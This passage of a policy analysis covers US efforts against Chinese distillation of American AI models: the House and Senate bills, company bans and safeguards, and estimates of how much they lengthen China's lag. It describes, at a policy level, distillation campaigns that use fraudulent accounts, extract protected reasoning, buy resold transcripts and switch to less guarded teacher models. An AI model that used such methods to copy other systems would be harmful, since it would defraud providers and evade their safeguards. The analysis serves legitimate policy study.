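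### How the two distillation bills differ

Two bills in Congress would give the government 180 days to identify distillers and the services that supply them with fraudulent accounts. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), with John Moolenaar. The Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), short for Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts, comes from Republicans Bill Hagerty and Tim Scott and Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto. The table compares the House bill, as introduced, with the Senate bill.

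| Question | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the assessment? | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Must distillers go on the Entity List? | No, a committee votes on it | Yes, unless the president grants a waiver |
| Does that include those found in the first assessment? | Apparently not, only those found later | Yes |
| Must the president freeze their assets? | No, but the president may | Yes, unless the president grants a waiver |

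The House text seems to let a developer avoid the Entity List vote if it stops copying after the first assessment, though it might still face sanctions and appear on a public list of attackers. Under the Senate bill, a developer that has already copied has less reason to stop, because past conduct is enough to get it listed. The House committee amended its bill before approving it, so this difference may have changed.

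Just Security prefers to let the president decide on penalties, because threatening a penalty is useful in bargaining only if the government can withhold it when the other side changes its behavior. But the president can also use that freedom to do nothing, as the June decision on DeepSeek suggests. The Senate bill would still let the president waive penalties, but only by certifying in writing to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest and explaining why. That seems a reasonable compromise, because it keeps room for bargaining but makes inaction harder to hide.

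FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the House bill, says distillation lets China get around chip export controls by copying American models instead of training its own. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agrees that existing law probably isn't enough but says the House bill defines an attack too broadly.

Under both bills, a foreign person can count as an attacker for breaking a company's terms against training other models, even without fraud. Neither bill limits the offense to companies from China or other adversaries. A French startup that bought access to Claude in its own name and broke Anthropic's terms by training a competing model could count as an attacker, and the Senate bill would then require sanctions unless the president waived them. An American startup that did the same wouldn't count, because both bills cover only foreign persons.

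This definition would leave companies with much of the power that a mandate is supposed to take from them. Anthropic, for example, could change which foreign companies risk sanctions by changing its terms, without a vote in Congress.

*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that critics want the law to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Such a law would still cover most of the campaigns Anthropic has described, but not the French startup. It might also miss a buyer of resold transcripts, such as SenseTime, though the government could pursue the foreign resellers that supply the accounts.

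### Speed and reach

Companies usually act faster than the government. Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of an attack. Under H.R. 8283, the government would have 210 days after the bill became law to decide on Entity List additions. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after it announced Kimi K3, so at that pace it could release two more models before the government's deadline.

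The case of Megaspeed, one of the companies listed in November, shows the same difference. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, but the Commerce Department didn't list Megaspeed until 17 months after that. Nvidia may have stopped because of the investigators' request, in which case government attention can have an effect long before a penalty.

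The government can also act quickly. In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a single order, and in November its rule on remote access to chips took effect the day it was published. But the June order also cut off honest customers. Uren thinks it probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because it effectively prevented everyone from using the models.

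The main advantage of a government mandate is that it would cover more companies than voluntary limits do. It could stop ByteDance from buying GPT models through Microsoft, as well as from buying Claude, and it would also apply to American companies that don't exist yet. New companies have the most reason to sell to customers their competitors refuse, because they need revenue and have little reputation to lose.

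A mandate would do less to curb the gray market. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China pay for smuggled access to American models, some at 70–90% below official prices. Resellers can charge so little partly because they use free sign-up credits, share subscriptions among customers, and sell conversation logs to model developers. These customers would keep the resellers in business even if sanctions deterred every distiller. Uren therefore doubts that anything short of an outright ban would work for long.

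He is more hopeful about penalties for particular companies. Alibaba, for example, is listed in New York and operates in the United States, so it has more to lose than an anonymous reseller. Such penalties would also hurt Americans who own its shares or use its models. Just Security warns that sanctions could disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and create legal problems for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

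The government can also demand bank records, bring criminal charges and seize servers, which companies cannot do. In 2024, American authorities shut down 911 S5, a criminal service that routed traffic through other people's home computers. Alibaba's fraudulent accounts also used home internet connections to hide where they came from. Shutting down the services behind such accounts could do more than banning the accounts one by one, though new services would probably replace the old ones.

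### Correcting mistakes

One company's ban does little to stop a distiller, and for the same reason it does limited harm to an honest customer. If Anthropic wrongly bars a Singapore software firm, the firm can probably buy a similar model from OpenAI or Google, but if the government wrongly bars it, no American company may serve it. A fair way to appeal is therefore more important to a wrongly barred customer when the ban is more effective.

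Neither companies nor the government give those they restrict a very good way to appeal. A customer barred by a company can usually appeal only to that company, which has no general duty to serve it. A company on the Entity List can ask the government to remove it, but officials must agree unanimously to do so, whereas they can add a company by majority vote. Courts have only limited power to review these decisions.

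Courts sometimes correct mistakes on other government lists. In January 2021, the Pentagon labeled Xiaomi a Chinese military company and barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued, a federal judge blocked the ban in March, and the Pentagon agreed to remove the label in May. Xiaomi could afford the lawsuit, but a small software firm might not survive four months without its main supplier.

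Both distillation bills would make it hard for an accused company to answer the evidence. They would let the government infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests, and much of that evidence would come from American competitors' private logs. The government couldn't reveal those competitors' confidential information in the published list of attackers without their permission, so a developer might appear on the list without seeing the evidence against it. The critics described by 何 want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, which would help considerably without revealing how companies detect attacks.

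A company can change its own rules in a day, so it can fix a bad rule quickly but can also drop a good one if sales fall. A statute gives companies and customers more certainty, but Congress may take years to correct it. Executive rules fall between the two in speed and certainty. In January 2026, for example, the Commerce Department eased its review of exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

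### Who answers for the decision

When a company decides which countries' businesses may use its models, it is making foreign policy without being elected. Anthropic's ownership rule, read literally, bars the Swedish manufacturer Volvo Cars because China's Geely controls it. Neither Congress nor the Swedish parliament voted on that rule. Anthropic's executives answer to its board and investors, who may care about things other than the national interest.

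Defenders of company rules can reply that every business chooses its customers, and that nobody else was going to act in time. A company also knows its own models and can adjust its rules to the risk. Anthropic gave Fable stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking than it gave Opus 4.6, and it can change them as soon as attackers find a way around them. Congress couldn't write that kind of detail into a law and keep it up to date.

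Officials at least answer to Congress, the courts and eventually voters, although this accountability didn't help the customers who lost Fable overnight in June. The government can also weigh harms that a company has no reason to consider, including those to allies and unrelated American exporters.

Chinese critics see little difference between company and government limits. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American companies and officials are working together to turn a commercial dispute into a security issue and exclude competitors. It objects that companies founded the Frontier Model Forum for safety research but now use it to coordinate against Chinese developers.

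Fudan University also points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained their Alpaca and Vicuna models on material from GPT models without being called thieves. That comparison leaves out the false accounts and stolen cards used in the Chinese campaigns, but it is a fair objection to bills that would treat a simple breach of terms as an attack only when a foreigner commits it.

Its other main example is weaker. The company behind Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use.

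Fudan University says the American measures may suddenly raise the cost of late-stage training and leave Chinese developers short of high-quality synthetic data. Over the longer term, it expects the measures to push those developers toward more fundamental innovation of their own.

### Trade talks and retaliation

A government can trade away its own rules in negotiations. NSTM-4 came three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and The Next Web described the protection of American AI as a negotiating chip. China wants the US to loosen technology controls and remove more than 1,000 Chinese companies from its blacklists. If the US blacklisted DeepSeek for distillation, it might later reverse that decision in return for a concession on something else, such as soybeans. Companies that had given up Chinese customers because of the rule would then have lost sales without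 getting the promised delay.

A government rule is also more likely to provoke retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry already threatened countermeasures in its September reply to the joint advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Liu Wei, a researcher in Beijing, accusing Washington of trying to create a justification for further sanctions.

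The ministry didn't say what it would do, but it has several options. In June, it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies with military ties, though that step was not linked to distillation (Xiong, 2026, *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list*). China can also restrict rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons.

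Such disputes can escalate quickly. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced broad new controls on rare earths. In November, the two governments suspended both measures for a year. H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act would each apply a similar 50% ownership test to distillers' affiliates or subsidiaries.

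Chinese retaliation can easily cost more than the lost sales. In the three-company example, a mandate costs the companies $600 million a year. If it also creates a 10% chance of retaliation that costs American manufacturers $10 billion, the expected cost rises by $1 billion. China could also retaliate against a company that acts alone, but Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it has few sales there to lose.

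### Splitting the job

The government and the companies can share the work. American banks already divide a similar job with the Treasury, which decides whom they may not serve. The banks check their customers against its lists and can be fined if they break the rules.

A law for frontier models could work in much the same way. Congress would decide which countries and what level of ownership the ban covers, so no company would lose customers to a less careful American competitor. Companies would still design safeguards and look for fraudulent accounts. The law could also protect them from antitrust claims when they share warnings, and entitle barred customers to a summary of the evidence and a decision on their appeals by a set deadline.

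The checks would add paperwork for cloud providers, which have already complained about the likely burden of H.R. 8283. Limiting the law to the most capable models would spare many smaller companies. Just Security also recommends giving businesses time to end existing contracts and issuing general licenses for dealings that the government doesn't want to disrupt.

If the US government isn't willing to risk retaliation over a broad customer ban, it could start with a law against fraudulent access, which would punish developers and resellers from any country who use false identities or stolen cards. Such a law would be easier to defend abroad and wouldn't affect honest Chinese customers. But it wouldn't solve the problem in the three-company example, because a Chinese developer could still buy openly from any American company willing to sell.

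## Have the restrictions lengthened the lag?

Safeguards against distillation have probably begun to slow some Chinese developers, but no published measure shows a longer lag yet. The most direct evidence is a Reuters report from November 26, 2026, in which unnamed sources said Z.ai's next flagship model was late, partly because of the safeguards. As a rough estimate, the four measures have so far added between zero and two months to the lag, nearly all of it through the safeguards.

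### The delayed models

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had missed that date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person thought new American limits on computing power could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

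Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, on November 23, three days before the report. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, the delay to GLM-5.5 has set Z.ai back less than the model's size suggests. GLM-5.5 is four times as large as GLM-5.4, and developers often run into trouble when they train a much larger model, so some of the delay may be unrelated to American policy.

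*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the safeguards had slowed its work too, but did not say by how much. For chips, Reuters does report an estimate: Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. That would put Kimi K4 in about mid-2027.

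Doubling the time between releases would raise the average lag, but by less than double. Suppose each new Kimi model is 3 months behind at release, and the lag then grows by a month every month until the next one. With six months between releases, the lag runs from 3 to 9 months and averages 6. With twelve months, it runs from 3 to 15 and averages 9. Smaller updates between releases would keep the average lag lower. Lambert's timeline of open-weight models lists Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, a year apart, so Moonshot's six-month figure must include releases in between, such as K2.5.

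Only one reported estimate gives the effect of distillation alone in months. DeepSeek's researchers calculated in October that their lag could grow from 3–6 months to 9 if they lost distillation completely, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Losing distillation would then add three to six months, the upper part of the one-to-six-month range suggested earlier. But the newspaper doesn't explain how anyone outside DeepSeek learned of the estimate, which is untested because nobody has cut DeepSeek off completely. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also attributes the same nine months to chip controls and the distillation crackdown together, not to the loss of distillation alone.

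Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and they do not seem to have confirmed or denied the account by early December. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* gives the account some indirect support. Citing people with direct knowledge, it describes Chinese developers rushing to copy Gemini because Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder targets. They would have little reason to switch if the old methods still worked well. There seem to be no similar reports of delays at Alibaba or MiniMax.

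### Chips and copying at the same time

Since November 19, American chip suppliers have needed a license to ship to some foreign data centers. The rule applies if the data center gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 330 newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU hours to train V3, which would take more than five months on 750 similar chips.

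Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. KIberblick cites a report that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to Kimi K3. Moonshot recently canceled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The News International. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips, but Reuters' source still expected the rule to affect the company.

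The dates help a little to separate the causes. Z.ai's delay from November to the end of the year had mostly built up before the computing rule took effect, so the safeguards and ordinary technical trouble are likelier causes. Reuters' source blamed the computing rule for any further delay. On that account, the safeguards explain at most a month or so of GLM-5.5's delay, while the computing rule could add three months or more.

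Comparing the lag before and after November 2026 won't show which policy changed it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the government and American AI companies clamping down at the same time. Comparing skills might help, because distillers mostly wanted coding and agent skills, whereas a chip shortage should slow a developer on everything. If Chinese models fell further behind in coding but not in, say, translation, the safeguards against distillation would be the likelier cause. This test is imperfect, because training agents takes a great deal of computing power.

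The lag could also grow without any new restriction. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July that China was 6 to 18 months behind, and blamed limited computing power, not a lack of talent (Li 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Anthropic agrees that limited computing power holds Chinese developers back, but says distillation and gaps in export controls keep them close.

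### What the published gaps show

Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index give no sign that Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 lengthened the lag. The table compares the best American and Chinese models at three points in time. The 2025 scores come from Epoch AI's data and the 2026 scores from SCSP.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 4, 2025 (ownership rule) | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 145.3 | 4.7 |
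| End of November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 163 | Kimi K3, 158 | 5 |

The gap nearly doubled between the first two rows, within three months of the rule, because Google released a much better model. The top Chinese score had been flat since July, before the rule existed. By the following summer, the gap was back to about 5 points. These scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-235B Thinking is 142 to 148.

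Other measures mostly show the lag shrinking or holding steady. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that it fell from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening chip controls. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. However, China Daily is a state newspaper, and a percentage gap in test scores is a poor measure of how long it takes to catch up.

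The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a trend line to open-weight models' lag on one general index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. The average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout the same period. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

The lag might have shrunk faster without the ownership rule, so this evidence doesn't rule out an effect. An effect of a month or two would also be hard to detect, because Epoch AI's measure of the Chinese lag varied from 4 to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

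The newer safeguards have had even less time to affect the data. Anthropic began applying its preserved-thinking check to accounts created from August 31, 2026, and OpenAI introduced its much stronger protection with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Few models trained entirely after either change have been released, because developers can spend months training on data they have already collected.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and had a lag of only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights, but it isn't a fair test of the safeguards. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra. The Thai news site RYT9's summary of that report says Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 both benefited. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract Astra's protected reasoning succeeded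 more than half the time. Kimi's short lag therefore shows how fast Moonshot could move with a poorly protected teacher model. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 should be better tests, but the computing rule will affect both.

### What a faster frontier does to the lag

The lag in months can shrink even when Chinese models are no closer in ability. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points corresponded to a lag of about four months, so the best models were gaining about 2 points a month. If they began gaining 4 points a month, the same 8-point gap would correspond to a lag of two months.

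The length of the tasks that models can complete shows the same effect. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Using data from METR, a group that tests AI models, Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose horizon doubled every 5.5 months. The closed models' advantage is then:

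ratio of horizons = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

If the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the open one can handle tasks of about 7 hours. Progress may already be faster than this assumes. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives a doubling time of about four months for software tasks. The table keeps the closed model's horizon at 12 hours and changes only the doubling time.

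| Doubling time | Follower's horizon if it stays 4.4 months behind | Lag if the ratio stays at 1.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 6.9 hours | 4.4 months |
| 4 months | 5.6 hours | 3.2 months |
| 3 months | 4.3 hours | 2.4 months |

When progress speeds up, a developer that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in ability, so its lag has to shrink for it to keep the same relative ability. A steady lag during 2026 could therefore hide a growing disadvantage for Chinese developers, whatever the cause of that disadvantage.

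Each month of delay also widens the leader's advantage more when progress is faster. It increases the ratio of the leader's horizon to the follower's by 13% if horizons double every 5.5 months, and by 26% if they double every three months.

Mozilla's figures also suggest that the lag may be shrinking. Open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's trend line is a reason not to rely on such forecasts.

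### How much does a smaller harvest hurt?

Anthropic says it has cut the reasoning that distillers collect by 90–99%, but the benefit to them may have fallen by less. A model probably learns more from the first million exchanges a developer collects than from the hundredth million, because later ones repeat much of what it has already learned.

Suppose the benefit is zero at 100,000 exchanges and rises with the logarithm of the number collected, reaching 100% at the 151 million that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba:

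benefit = log(exchanges ÷ 100,000) ÷ log(1,510)

Every tenfold increase then adds the same benefit. Going from 100,000 to 151 million takes about 3.18 tenfold increases, so each adds about 31% of the total. Cutting the harvest by 90% undoes one tenfold increase and removes about 31% of the benefit, while cutting it by 99% undoes two and removes about 63%.

Nobody has measured the real curve, so this one is an assumption, and other plausible curves give very different answers:

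| Assumed curve | Benefit lost after a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, starting at 100,000 exchanges | 31% | 63% |
| Logarithm, starting at 1 million | 46% | 92% |
| Square root of the number of exchanges | 68% | 90% |
| Levels off, with half the maximum benefit at 5 million | 22% | 76% |
| Straight line | 90% | 99% |

The straight line is the least realistic, since it implies that the last exchange is as useful as the first. The curve that levels off may be more accurate if Alibaba collected far more than it could use. On that curve, a 90% cut removes little of the benefit but a 99% cut removes most of it, so it would help to know where Anthropic's true figure lies in its range of 90–99%.

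A safeguard that only slightly hinders Alibaba could be a serious problem for a developer that collects fewer exchanges. On the first curve, a developer that collected 3.4 million exchanges, as Zhipu did in 17 days, would lose 65% of the benefit of distillation if that number were cut by 90%, and all of it if the number were cut by 99%.

If American outputs save a leading developer one to six months, the first curve implies a delay of 0.3 to 1.9 months for a 90% cut and 0.6 to 3.8 months for a 99% cut. The delay so far should be smaller, because Anthropic's figures cover only reasoning taken from Claude and developers still have the text they collected earlier.

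### How developers adapt

Constantin reports that Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Reuters' source said that those companies' latest releases made them attractive substitutes. Losing access to one teacher model sets a developer back only by the gap between that model and the next-best one it can use. If Gemini were a month behind GPT at some skill, switching would set Moonshot back about a month on that skill, plus the work of building a new collection system. On skills where Gemini was better, Moonshot would lose nothing. If Google tightened its safeguards as much as its competitors have, the setback would grow quickly, because there are few other good teachers.

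Developers can also buy transcripts of other people's conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, noted in September that this was harder to stop than direct attacks. An honest customer's transcript comes from ordinary use, so it doesn't look like an attack. But it includes only the reasoning that the customer could see, usually a summary, and a buyer can't choose the questions. Transcripts are therefore a better source of realistic tasks and finished code than of detailed reasoning.

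The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Chinese developers already use sophisticated quality checks to detect American countermeasures. These checks should shorten the time developers waste on spoiled data.

Chinese developers can also rely more on their own data, by using their best models to write tasks and grade answers and by learning from their own customers' sessions. A Chinese teacher model that is three months behind can help with most of what an American one does, but not with skills that only the newest American models have. As tilmanr and Schaeffer note, developers can also buy ready-made reinforcement learning tasks, and blocking access to Claude or GPT does not prevent this. There is little public evidence of how far Chinese developers have replaced the outputs of American models with these alternatives.

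Moonshot is also adapting to the computing rule. According to Constantin, it is trying harder to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Both changes take time and money that Moonshot could otherwise spend on replacing the data it has lost, so the two restrictions together may delay it more than either would alone.

### How much delay has each measure added?

The estimates below are judgments about a leading Chinese developer in early December 2026. They leave out the computing rule.

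| Measure | Direct evidence of delay | Estimated delay so far |
|---|---|---|
| Customer bans | None | Zero to a few weeks |
| Terms of use | None | Zero |
| Hidden reasoning and other safeguards | Unnamed sources at or near Z.ai and Moonshot | Zero to two months |
| Limits on open weights | None, because no limits are in force | Zero |

Customer bans have made access more expensive, but Chinese developers have still obtained new models quickly. MiniMax redirected much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and on October 23 Moonshot launched a model that had reportedly learned from it. Moonshot would have had about seven weeks to get access, collect data and train its model. A ban can still delay a developer by a few weeks if it loses its accounts at a bad moment. Bans also make the other safeguards more effective, because Anthropic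 can apply stricter checks to the new accounts that banned users have to open. There is no sign that withholding the Mythos models slowed Z.ai.

Terms of use have probably not delayed the developers that Anthropic accuses, since those developers ignored them. The terms may have slowed Chinese companies that buy access openly through Microsoft and want to keep their contracts, but nobody has published evidence for or against this.

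Safeguards could explain a month or so of GLM-5.5's delay. The upper estimate of their effect is higher because Moonshot's work has also slowed, by an unknown amount, and other developers may have had trouble that they haven't disclosed. The lower estimate is zero because Z.ai might have missed its date anyway and Moonshot found other models to copy from. The delay from safeguards could grow as the text that developers collected before August becomes outdated. DeepSeek's reported estimate suggests that it could reach three to six months at most, but only if copying from Google, Meta and the resellers became as hard as copying from the best-protected models is now.
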